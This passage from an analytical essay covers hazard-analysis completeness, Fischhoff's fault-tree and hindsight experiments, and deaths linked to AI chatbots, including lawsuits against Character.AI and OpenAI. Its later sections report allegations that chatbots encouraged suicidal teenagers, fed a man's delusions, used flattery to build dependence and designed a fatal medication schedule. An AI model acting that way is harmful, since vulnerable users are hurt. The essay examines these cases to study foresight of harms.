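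That is impressive for one plant, but the comparison began with an accident that the HAZOP team had missed, so STPA could not have done worse. A fairer test would also include accidents that a HAZOP team had foreseen and count how many an STPA team missed. Leveson, who developed STPA, says that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning.

Consultants who run hazard analyses explain the omissions differently. Baybutt, of Primatech, lists ten reasons for them in *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents* (Baybutt, 2003). A team may never have heard of the cause, for example, or may have discussed the accident and judged it not credible. Miller and Lakhani describe how teams commonly dismiss a scenario as "double jeopardy" because it would take several independent failures at once, although major accidents usually do involve several failures.

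Baybutt thinks it is unfair to blame a team every time an accident was not on its list of hazards, but he still calls hazard analysis the best tool available for finding accidents in advance. He wrote partly with lawsuits in mind, and his company has an interest in both conclusions. Suokas's figure of 71 per cent gives some independent support to the second conclusion.

Other consultants say that the usual studies are poor and that the fuller ones they sell would find most of what is missing. *Business Case for PHA of Procedures* says that about 80 per cent of major accidents happen during start-up, shutdown, maintenance and other non-routine work, and that the usual studies find only 5 to 10 per cent of the scenarios for those three. *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* (2017) claims a return of nearly 1,000 to 1 on analysing non-routine work properly.

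If 80 per cent of major accidents happen outside routine operation, and a usual study finds only 5 to 10 per cent of the scenarios for them, then even a study that found every accident in routine operation would contain only 24 to 28 per cent of major accidents. This assumes that the scenarios found were no likelier than the rest to happen. The result is far below either Finnish figure. The Finnish researchers counted hazards and contributors, which are easier to list than complete scenarios, so the figures do not directly contradict each other. But a low figure also helps the consultants sell more analysis. Both sides agree that maintenance is a weak spot, and Suokas and Pyy, who had nothing to sell, had already found this in 1988.

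## Experiments on incomplete lists of causes

An incomplete hazard analysis does less harm if its users allow for what is missing. Kaplan and Garrick's residual category, the "other" line at the end of a scenario list, is meant for this. In 1978 the American psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published a test of how well people fill in such a category. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) repeats the figures.

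### A car that will not start

The psychologists showed college students a fault tree for a car that fails to start and asked how many of every 100 such failures each branch would cause. Ninety-three students saw six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh called "all other problems". Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. They told all the students that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

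The students with the full tree attributed 39 per cent of the delays to the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and 7.8 per cent to "other". Students who never saw those three branches should have given "other" the combined 46.8 per cent if they had noticed the gap, but they gave it 14 per cent.

| Who judged | Branches removed | "Other" should have received | "Other" received | Share of the missing causes that reached "other" |
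|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

People assigned the rest of the probability to the branches still shown. The battery's share rose from 26 to 43 per cent because the diagram no longer mentioned the starting system or the ignition. A second study found the same effect, and people who saw a diagram with missing branches also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely. That lower estimate of the total risk is worse for anyone deciding whether a machine is safe enough to use.

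The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues called them almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. That seems harsh, because with the same branches missing, the mechanics moved 41 per cent of the missing causes to "other", compared with 16 per cent for the students. But only 13 mechanics judged the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

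The share that "other" should have received is based on the judgements of people who saw the full tree, so it may not match garage records. If the full tree also left out some causes, these people probably gave "other" too little as well, and the real shortfall was bigger than the one in the table.

### Why "other" gets too little

One explanation is availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Seeing a branch in the diagram makes examples of it easier to recall. Another explanation is that some causes fit more than one branch. A corroded cable between the battery and the starter motor could belong under the battery or the starting system, so people whose diagram omits the starting system may reasonably put it under the battery. Readers may also trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important, and so conclude that "other"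 must be small.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations: availability, ambiguity, and trust in the diagram. They varied how credible they made the tree sound, and they separately watched people think of causes and sort causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity made it worse wherever the tree's designer could not remove that ambiguity. Trust in the diagram explained none of the shortfall. This suggests that a disclaimer would not solve the problem, and the students in the car study had already read one.

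*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports five studies that suggest a further cause. People seem to start by dividing the probability equally among the categories they see, and then adjust too little towards what they believe. Each category starts at about 14 per cent when there are seven and at 25 per cent when there are four.

This can't be the whole explanation of the car study, because all three groups gave "other" less than 25 per cent. If they had started at 25 and moved towards the correct figure of 44 per cent or more, they would have ended up above 25. They must also have believed that little was missing, as the availability explanation predicts. The five studies also found that availability and ambiguity could not fully account for their results, so both explanations are probably partly right.

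The person who draws the tree influences the answer. Slovic and colleagues found that people attributed about 30 per cent more failures to a set of problems when it appeared as two branches instead of one. An analyst who divides "robot strikes worker" into "during maintenance" and "during production" may unintentionally make such a strike look more likely.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, put such effects into a general theory, in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

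P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking a description, by naming the particular cases it covers, usually increases its support. Suppose a water heater has stopped working for one of three reasons, such as a faulty thermostat, and each has a support of 4 when named. Any two of them lumped together as "something else" have a support of only 5, although they would have 8 if named separately. Someone who judges the thermostat against "something else" will give it a probability of 4/9, or 44 per cent. If they judge the other two reasons in the same way, the three probabilities add up to 133 per cent.

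A residual category is the extreme case of a description that nobody has unpacked. The theory predicts that people will give it too little probability when it appears beside a list of named scenarios, and the car study found this.

The formula is only approximate. It implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities add up to 100 per cent. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found pairs that added up to more and pairs that added up to less, and proposed an extended theory that allows for both.

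The car study also fits less neatly than it first seems, because adding detail within a branch made little difference, and merely mentioning a branch was enough for people to judge how much trouble it would cause. Perhaps detail matters mainly when it gives people another item to estimate. If so, a short heading such as "maintenance" gets a danger most of the attention that a full description would, though an engineer would still need more detail to know where to put a guard.

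Tversky and Koehler found that the effect is weaker when people judge frequencies than when they judge probabilities. The students in the car study judged frequencies, estimating how many of every 100 delays had each cause, and still failed to account for most of the delays due to causes left off the list. An analyst who asks for probabilities may get worse estimates.

Listing the ways a technology could fail can also make it seem more dangerous than it is. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who tries to reassure an audience about burying nuclear waste in salt by explaining how improbable each possible leak is. The audience may think, "I didn't realize there were that many things that could go wrong." We can't use psychology to settle whether the audience or the engineer is closer to the truth, because that depends on how often such leaks happen.

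People are more likely to list causes that come to mind easily. Two American newspapers printed about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Readers' estimates of how many people each cause killed had a correlation of about 0.70 with the coverage, though newspapers may also print what their readers already worry about. The attention given to trolley problems before the Tempe crash, and to drones hitting airliners, looks like the same preference for vivid deaths.

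### Experts who are too sure

Experts also made errors in other studies that Slovic and colleagues describe. In one, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before the clay under it gave way. Each also gave a range that was supposed to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the true height. None of the ranges contained it. If the ranges had been as good as the engineers thought, and their errors unrelated, the chance that all seven would miss was under 1 per cent (0.5⁷).

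The chance that an analysis is wrong matters most when the risk it calculates is tiny. The physicist John Holdren argued in 1976 that nuclear plants were so complex that a safety analysis was likely to contain serious errors, and that this made its tiny probabilities meaningless. Suppose an analysis calculates one failure in a billion hours, but there is a 1 per cent chance that it has left out something important and the true rate is one in 100,000 hours. The expected rate is then about 0.01 × 0.00001 failures per hour, or one in ten million hours, which is 100 times the calculated rate. Almost all of the risk comes from the possible omission, so further work on the listed failures would hardly reduce it. The same objection applies to Boeing's figure for the 737 Max.

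Slovic and colleagues also collected common ways that experts overlook pathways, and several of them recur among the first deaths. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that losing pressure in the cargo hold would wreck the flight controls. Similarly, nobody at Fort Myer had written that a propeller could disable the tail. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on the flood plain, and the average yearly loss went up. The workers who leaned on elevator gates had also changed their behaviour in response to a safeguard. A team could use these cases as prompts, much as a HAZOP team uses guide words.

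### Knowing how it ended

Anyone who looks for missed warnings after a death already knows what to look for. Fischhoff had studied that problem before the car experiment, in a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

In his first experiment, people read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups read the description plus a final sentence stating how the event had ended, which was false for three of these groups.

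| Outcome of the war | Average estimate, not told the outcome | Average estimate, told that this had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff repeated this with other events and groups. In all 24 comparisons, people who believed an outcome had happened rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The more surprising the outcome, the more the report of it changed people's estimates.

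People's beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. One sentence in the description said British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. People who believed the British had won rated its importance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, and those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.11. This is why warnings look clearer after a death. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote about the attack on Pearl Harbor that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear".

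Raising an estimate after learning the outcome can be reasonable, since the outcome is evidence about how such wars go. Fischhoff therefore told a new group the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. When he asked others to guess what students who didn't know the outcome had said, the error was 8.7 points, so trying to set the knowledge aside barely helped.

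FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the experiment and two failures. The successful one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021), repeated the version with instructions to ignore the outcome. It had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. If the estimates follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that about 73 per cent of the people who know the outcome give a higher estimate than the average of those who don't. In Fischhoff's first experiment the figure was just over 70 per cent.

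Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no difference. Pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12, which would put only 55 per cent of one group above the other group's average. They report an interval from 0.07 to 0.37, which is so lopsided around 0.12 that a minus sign may be missing before the 0.07, in which case the true effect could be zero. The other failure that FORRT lists, from 2024, also looked at depressive symptoms and reports its result in almost the same words, so the two may be one study.

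The size of the effect in these short written stories is therefore uncertain, but hindsight bias itself has wider support. Fischhoff's own retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), cites evidence from medical diagnosis, patent disputes, court cases and safety engineering. It also concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct what they could have known might reduce it.

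### Counting the warnings that came to nothing

The foresight grades depend only on what someone wrote before a death, and another of Fischhoff's studies supports that rule. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, he asked people to estimate how likely various outcomes were. Afterwards, they remembered giving the outcomes that happened higher probabilities than they actually had. An engineer who remembers worrying about a faulty part may be making the same mistake.

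Relying on documents from before the death reduces hindsight bias but does not remove it, because the researcher still knows how the person died when choosing which documents matter. Suppose a company's files contain 50 warnings, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of resembling whatever accident eventually happens. The chance that at least one will match is 64 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), even if the people who wrote them had no special insight. With only five warnings the chance is about 10 per cent, so a match is much stronger evidence of foresight. A researcher should therefore count the warnings that did not come true as well as the one that did.

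The foresight grades don't include that count. A 2 for Selfridge's crash or the Grosvenor Hotel lift means that somebody had written down part of the pathway, but a reader at the time may not have been able to pick that sentence out from the others.

Some warnings are not followed by a death because someone acted on them, and others because luck has so far prevented one. Uber's disciplinary files on operators' phone use were warnings of the second kind, and counting them as false alarms would have been a mistake. A useful count separates warnings that led to a safeguard, warnings of conditions that persisted without causing harm, and warnings that were wrong.

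Fischhoff's design also suggests a stricter test. A researcher could give the old documents to people who don't know how the first death happened and ask them for the probability of each of several possible pathways, including the true one. The warning was clear if they put 60 per cent on the true pathway, but looks clear only in hindsight if they put 10 per cent on it. This test would work for the Korean spraying helicopter, which few people have heard of, but hardly for Tempe, which is well known.

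### Imagining that it has already happened

Hindsight may also help people list causes. In a *premortem*, a team about to start a project imagines that the project has already failed, and each member writes down why.

Fischhoff's third experiment gives some support to the idea, since students who had read an outcome gave more reasons for their estimates than those who had not. He suggested that knowing what happened makes it easier to know where to look for reasons. But about three-quarters of the students who had read an outcome were explaining one that never happened, so a long list of reasons from a premortem may not include the right ones.

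Fischhoff also mentions five experiments in which he set the possible outcomes in either the past or the future, and this made no difference to people's estimates. So if premortems work, the past tense is probably not the reason. Telling people that the failure is certain may matter more, because it stops them from arguing about whether it could happen, as hazard teams often do when they dismiss a scenario as "double jeopardy".

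Fischhoff compares working backwards to solving a maze from the exit, which can hide the places where someone coming from the entrance would get lost. A team that imagines one failure may settle on one convincing story, so it would do better to run several premortems, each starting from a different person's death. For a factory robot, one might begin with a maintenance worker crushed by a machine that seemed to have stopped, and another with the death of a visitor who didn't know what the machine was. A last one could begin with a death that isn't on the team's list, so that people have to spell out what "other" might include.

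### From students to safety teams

The car study tested whether people notice gaps in a list that somebody else wrote. The students were more like a regulator or manager reading a finished hazard analysis than like a HAZOP team, which spends days or months on its own list and includes people who know the plant. The study is therefore better evidence that readers fail to allow for omissions than that teams make them. The Finnish comparisons of hazard analyses with real accidents are stronger evidence that teams make omissions, because they covered working plants.

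The experiments on equal splitting found that the bias shrinks as people learn more about the subject, and the mechanics' results fit that. But leading experts in decision analysis, who know a great deal about probability, still showed the bias. Mechanics have seen many cars that wouldn't start, whereas nobody has comparable experience before the first death from a new technology. Even the engineers who built the machine may therefore be closer to the students than to the mechanics when they estimate how likely "other" causes are.

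A team could do better than its members working alone if they overlook different causes. The mechanics worked from the same printed tree, so the study provides little evidence on this. But an outsider with a different background, such as a maintenance worker from another firm, might add more to the list than another engineer.

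## Deaths linked to AI, and the lists of harms drawn up before them

When an elevator counterweight falls through a car, there is little doubt about what killed the passengers. Deaths linked to AI are often harder to explain, because a chatbot produces only text, and other things in the person's life may also have contributed. There are now enough of these deaths to compare with the lists of harms that researchers and developers have drawn up, but the comparison depends on establishing what happened and how certain it is.

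### Five kinds of incident

For *Death by AI*, a survey published in April 2026, Tuovinen searched three public databases for incidents in which AI had killed someone or could have. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and had about 1,000 entries. The AIAAIC repository also covers algorithms that are not AI. The third, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses AI to pick incidents out of the news. Tuovinen sorted the results into five categories.

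| Category | Examples | Doubt about the AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | Car crashes, military drones | Often nobody knows whether the software was in control |
| Essential services | A gunfire detector used by police, a ranking of liver transplant patients | Some of the systems may not use AI |
| Hazardous guidance | Drivers who died following navigation directions | Most reports about generative AI describe a danger and no injury |
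| Algorithmic recommendations | Deaths after watching videos on social media | A handful of cases cannot establish a cause |
| Conversational agents | Two suicides, an attempt to kill Queen Elizabeth II | People suspect the chatbot's influence but have not proved it |

Robots were by far the largest category, with more than 50 incidents. Well over 30 of these were crashes of self-driving or partly self-driving cars, mostly Teslas, and about 15 involved weapons or other military uses. The total overstates AI's role, because industrial robots usually follow fixed programs, surgeons control surgical robots remotely, and a person decided to attack in almost all of the military cases. The disputed Kargu-2 incident in Libya may be an exception.

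Many of the systems in the essential services category were supposed to protect people. They included a suicide prevention system for American veterans and a Spanish system for predicting domestic violence, which had wrongly assessed a woman who was later murdered. Like the safety pole in the Michigan robot cell, these systems could contribute to the harm they were meant to prevent. But a wrong assessment does so by leaving people without help, and compared with a crushed chest, that is much harder to see.

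Tuovinen had no second person to check the sorting and calls the findings tentative. The databases add uncertainty too. The AI Incident Database accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event", according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), so an entry may be unproven. The paper argues that AI harms are so underreported that even a database that overcounts some probably gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds. For deaths, the errors probably differ by category. Reporters cover a fatal Tesla crash whether or not Autopilot was on, which inflates the robot total, while a suicide may never reach a database if nobody reads the dead person's chat history.

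### Papers about death that were not about chatbots killing anyone

Tuovinen also searched an index of academic publications for English-language papers that mentioned AI, ethics and death, and found 84. Many were about using AI in medicine to prevent deaths, and only 39 made it into the final classification. Fifteen of the 39 dealt with machines that harm people deliberately, such as autonomous weapons or self-driving cars that choose a victim in a version of the trolley problem. Eight were about digitally resurrecting the dead, mostly through "griefbots", which imitate a dead person for the bereaved. Three were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence.

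Two papers were about virtual companions. One considered whether they could relieve loneliness and so prevent early deaths, and the other found that people may grieve intensely when they lose a companion. Neither was about a companion contributing to its user's death, as in the cases recorded in the incident databases.

Tuovinen concluded from this comparison that we may understand systems that lead people to violence or suicide through "subtle psychological influence" less well than systems that take part directly in life-or-death decisions. Researchers can examine a decision about a transplant or a target because it happens at a particular moment and has an input and an output. A chatbot's influence is spread over many messages, each of which may look harmless. Tuovinen added that people from different cultures disagree about what a safe reply is, and that emotional attachment may be part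 of what makes a companion chatbot useful, so a designer can't simply remove it.

The conclusion is plausible, but the search is weak evidence for it. Tuovinen searched for incidents using "death", "suicide", "kill" and several other words, but searched only for papers that used both "death" and "ethics". A psychiatric study of chatbots and suicide could easily have used neither word. Tuovinen accepts that safety researchers may write in terms that the search missed. Repeating the search for papers with the longer list of words would show how much of the gap is real.

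Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, point out that both of the databases they used define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up slowly are unlikely to appear. A growing dependence on a chatbot would be recorded only once it led to a sudden event. Uber's files on operators using their phones showed a safeguard failing months before anyone died, but incident databases aren't designed to record that kind of warning.

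### Suicide after long conversations

The first reported suicide after long conversations with a chatbot happened in Belgium in 2023. Most of the detailed allegations since then have come from American lawsuits.

Sewell Setzer III, who was 14 and had been struggling with his mental health, died in 2024. He had been talking to a *Game of Thrones* chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google in a federal court in Florida that October. The judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as free speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

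According to Fortune (2026), the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle the case along with several others before a jury heard it, and the filings contain no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's lawsuit and gave the two sides 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement makes foresight harder to judge, because a trial might have shown what Character.AI had in writing, as the federal investigation did for Uber.

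Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first suit of this kind against OpenAI in August 2025. They said that ChatGPT had isolated their son Adam, 16, from the people he loved and become his "suicide coach" before his death that spring. In a November filing, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. The company said that Adam had told the chatbot he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

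That number supports both sides. It suggests that OpenAI had a safeguard that kept working as designed, but it also means that a boy saw the same sort of advice over 100 times and went on with the conversation. Someone who hears an alarm that often learns to ignore it, as the Therac-25 operators learned to press a key and continue. The two sides disagree about whether the chatbot discouraged him the rest of the time, and a count of the referrals can't settle that.

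By December 2026 the Raines' case was one of many. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 lawsuits that one San Francisco judge is handling together, though not all of them concern deaths. Of three that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October, one concerns a death and two concern damage to mental health. Other suits over deaths include one about a woman who had talked to the chatbot on the night she killed herself, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. Her mother blames the chatbot's design.

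The October death suit is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. He had used ChatGPT since 2023, at first for schoolwork. His family's lawyers say that after he mentioned a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius, the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor and brought up dark ideas he hadn't asked about. They say that in late March 2026 he asked it whether he should kill himself, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted the emergency services.

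In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father says the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. That count shows what the conversations were about, but any long discussion of Stoicism would contain those words. The full transcript would be much better evidence, particularly the parts showing who brought up death and what the chatbot did next.

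### What the courts have left open

The parties in these cases do not dispute that a young person died after talking to a chatbot at length, at least sometimes about suicide. They disagree about whether the chatbot's replies made the death more likely and, if so, whether its maker is legally responsible.

Some of the rulings are less important than they sound. In the spring of 2026 a federal judge let a case continue over a murder-suicide in which OpenAI's chatbot had allegedly fed the delusions of a mentally unwell man who became violent. The judge did not decide what caused the deaths. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, OpenAI had argued only that the case was too similar to one in a state court, and the judge rejected that argument.

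In San Francisco, a central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The families say it is a product, and that choices such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are defects in it. If the court agrees, the families can use strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can owe damages for a defect even if it was careful. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would leave the families to rely on claims such as negligence, where what a careful company would have foreseen matters much more. The court would then look more closely at what OpenAI knew, and when.

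### Cause and coincidence

If a chatbot has a very large number of users, some of them will die by suicide whatever it says to them, so a list of deaths can't show that the chatbot is dangerous.

Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot regularly, and 1 in 10,000 of them, or 10,000 people, would die by suicide in a given year without it. If the chatbot raises the risk by 1 per cent, 100 more people die, and if it lowers the risk by 1 per cent, perhaps by persuading some people to phone a helpline, 100 fewer die. Either way, thousands of families lose someone who used it, and some of them will find painful conversations on that person's phone.

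The content of those conversations is better evidence. Suppose the chatbot causes 100 extra deaths, and half of them leave a transcript in which it plainly encouraged the person. Suppose such a transcript also turns up in one in 200 of the other 10,000 deaths, which would have happened anyway. Each group then has 50 transcripts, so a family that holds one and blames the chatbot has an even chance of being right. These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the one-in-200 rate, which nobody outside the companies is in a good position to estimate.

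Settling the cause matters less for prevention. An attentive operator in Tempe would probably have saved Elaine Herzberg, whatever made the software misidentify her. A chatbot that someone in danger talks to every day has many chances to intervene, and by arguing in its defence that its chatbot did so more than 100 times, OpenAI accepts that the chatbot should try.

### Warnings before each death

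A legal complaint about one death can serve as a written warning about the next, even if a jury later rejects it.

| Death | Written beforehand | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2023 | A heading on threats to human autonomy in a published taxonomy | At least 1, if the heading came first |
| Sewell Setzer III, 2024 | Reports of the Belgian death | At least 2 |
| Adam Raine, 2025 | Garcia's complaint against Character.AI | 3 |
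| Mathias Habib, 2026 | The Raines' complaint against OpenAI | 3 |

The grade for the Belgian death is a minimum. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, drew up one of the most widely used lists of harms from language models, with "human autonomy and integrity" as one of its six groups. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) dates the list to 2022 in one place and 2023 in another, so the heading may have appeared too late to count. Even if it appeared in time, such a broad heading would earn only a 1. A published test from before 2023 in which a chatbot gave a dangerous answer to a suicidal user would raise the grade to 2, or to 3 if the test described a person who had come to depend on the chatbot.

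A chatbot encouraged the man who tried to kill the Queen, and his attempt must have taken place by September 2022, when she died. Tuovinen found that he and the people in the two suicide cases were emotionally attached to their chatbots. Anyone who knew about his attachment before the Belgian death could have seen most of the pathway, although his case led to violence against another person rather than suicide. Whether his case counts as a warning depends on when somebody first recorded the chatbot's part in it.

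A strict grader might give Adam Raine's death a 2, because Garcia's complaint concerned a platform where people talk to invented characters. Many people use ChatGPT for work, so its engineers could have thought the problem wasn't theirs. Federal investigators left Uber out of their advice after the Williston crash for a similar reason. But both complaints describe a troubled teenager who confided in a chatbot instead of other people, and that pathway had been public for about six months when Adam died.

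OpenAI has no such excuse in the Habib case. The Raines' complaint named the company, which answered it in court about five months before Mathias died. If his family's account is accurate, his death, like the Michigan robot death, followed a failure to act on a warning.

In another of the San Francisco cases, Tech Justice Law says that a man's death was one of the "foreseeable consequences" of releasing an inadequately tested product to so many people. That claim would earn a foresight grade only if the lawyers found a document to support it, and the state lawsuits suggest where one might be. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight states sued the company on 14 October 2026, arguing among other things that whistleblowers and people inside the company had indicated that it should be aware of the dangers.

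The eight suits share whole passages, so they amount to one argument filed in eight courts rather than eight independent findings. The states also cite the chatbots' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was building dependence on purpose. Florida had sued in June, followed by Texas on 23 October (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*) and Oregon on 17 November (Campbell, 2026, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*).

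### Shootings and medicines

Other lawsuits allege that conversations with AI led to deaths in different ways. A woman has sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, saying that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, saying it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

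That reply raises an old disagreement among judges about how broadly to describe an accident. OpenAI may well have had no idea that this man would attack this university, but it could hardly have been surprised that one of its many users would talk about violence and then commit it. Whether the shooting counts as foreseeable may depend on which description the court chooses.

OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports a much more specific allegation from the families of victims in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. They say that OpenAI's safety team recommended referring the attacker's account to the authorities, and that executives responsible for public relations overruled it. OpenAI disputes their description of its decisions. If the families are right, somebody had identified the person and the danger before the shooting, which would score 3, and the failure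 to act would be even clearer than in the Habib case. If OpenAI is right, the score depends on what its staff wrote about the account, which a trial could reveal.

The death of a woman with epilepsy in 2026 may be of a more ordinary kind. Her parents say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to reduce the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Tuovinen searched the databases in 2025 and found that almost all the reports of unsafe information from generative AI described something that could kill a person who acted on it. The clearest injury was in an anecdote about a family hospitalised after eating mushrooms that an AI-written guidebook had led them to pick. These reports justify a 2 if the parents are right, because people had already recorded dangerous advice from generative AI and the possibility that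 somebody would follow it.

### What the lists contain

Rao and colleagues compared two lists of AI risks with a record of what has gone wrong. They extracted the first list, of 2,863 risks, from model cards, the descriptions that developers attach to AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. The second is a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) repository of 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks. The record is the AI Incident Database, with 869 incidents.

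Developers mostly wrote about technical problems, such as bias and the limits of their models, and such problems accounted for over half of the recorded harms. Researchers wrote more about governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together accounted for under 15 per cent. Neither group paid much attention to fraud and manipulation. Rao and colleagues think this is because such harms depend on what people do, which is hard to predict. Suokas and Pyy found the same weakness in hazard analyses of process plants.

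Developers documented risks less thoroughly than the size of their catalogue suggests. Only 14 per cent of about 461,000 model cards had a section on risks. Most of those sections left the template's request for details unanswered, and 96 per cent were exact copies of others. Only 2,672 cards, about 0.6 per cent of the total, had a risk section of their own. In October 2022, shortly before the Belgian death, 322 of 32,111 cards had one, or 1 per cent.

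These figures describe what developers wrote down, but comparing them with incidents gives weaker evidence about foresight. Each list contains distinct risks, with duplicates removed, so the share that concerns fraud depends on how many ways people found to describe it. An engineer who wrote "someone may use this to deceive people" once would have foreseen the harm but added little to that share. The incidents come from news reports, and journalists prefer some harms to others. Rao and colleagues also used a language model to sort the risks into categories. Its labels matched the MIT repository's own 83 per cent of the time in a check, and disagreements were most common for malicious use and misinformation, two of the subjects on which the main conclusion rests. Rao and colleagues argue that many of these disagreements were borderline cases, not mistakes.

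Li and colleagues combined two existing taxonomies of harm, one of them DeepMind's, and tried to fit 499 incidents involving generative AI into the result. The final list had 41 harms, and apart from reorganising the privacy harms, they had to add only one, overburdening ecosystems. The fit was close partly because the lists' writers had already read about similar incidents, which makes it weaker evidence of foresight. One of the two taxonomies had been tested on public incident reports, and the privacy harms came from a study of 321 such reports.

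Their second result is more useful. They also started from an earlier list of engineering failures in AI systems, which needed much more work. They had to add new entries because many of the incidents came from the way people used the system. On the foresight scale, the lists reach a 1 because they included nearly every kind of harm, but they often fall short of a 2 because they didn't include how the harm came about.

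Long lists can also seem more predictive than they are, because a list of 967 risks will almost certainly include a heading that fits whatever happens next. A developer who reads "threats to human agency" would not learn from it that a lonely teenager might ask a homework assistant whether to go on living. The developer would have known which conversations to test from the description in the Raines' complaint.

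Some people who write lists of AI dangers would object to judging those lists by whether they predicted the first deaths. A company safety framework written for mass-casualty risks, such as a pandemic started with a chatbot's help, was never meant to predict a single suicide, so it would be unfair to fault it for leaving suicide out. This is a good objection, because a rare disaster can account for most of the expected deaths and still be unlikely to cause the first. But it excuses only the framework, and whoever released the chatbot still needed a separate list of the ordinary ways a conversation could end in a death, and someone to update it as complaints came in.

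## Listing scenarios in forecasts of AI risk

No AI system has yet caused a disaster that killed thousands of people, so forecasters have no past cases to count. Many write down ways one could happen, as a HAZOP team does before a plant opens. Others estimate the chance directly, without specifying how it would happen.

### Three questions

Scenario-based forecasts of AI risk mostly borrow from probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers have long used for spacecraft and nuclear plants. Kaplan and Garrick defined a risk as the answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Each line of their scenario list answers all three, so they wrote the risk as a set of triplets:

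R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

where s is a scenario, p is its probability and x is the damage it does.

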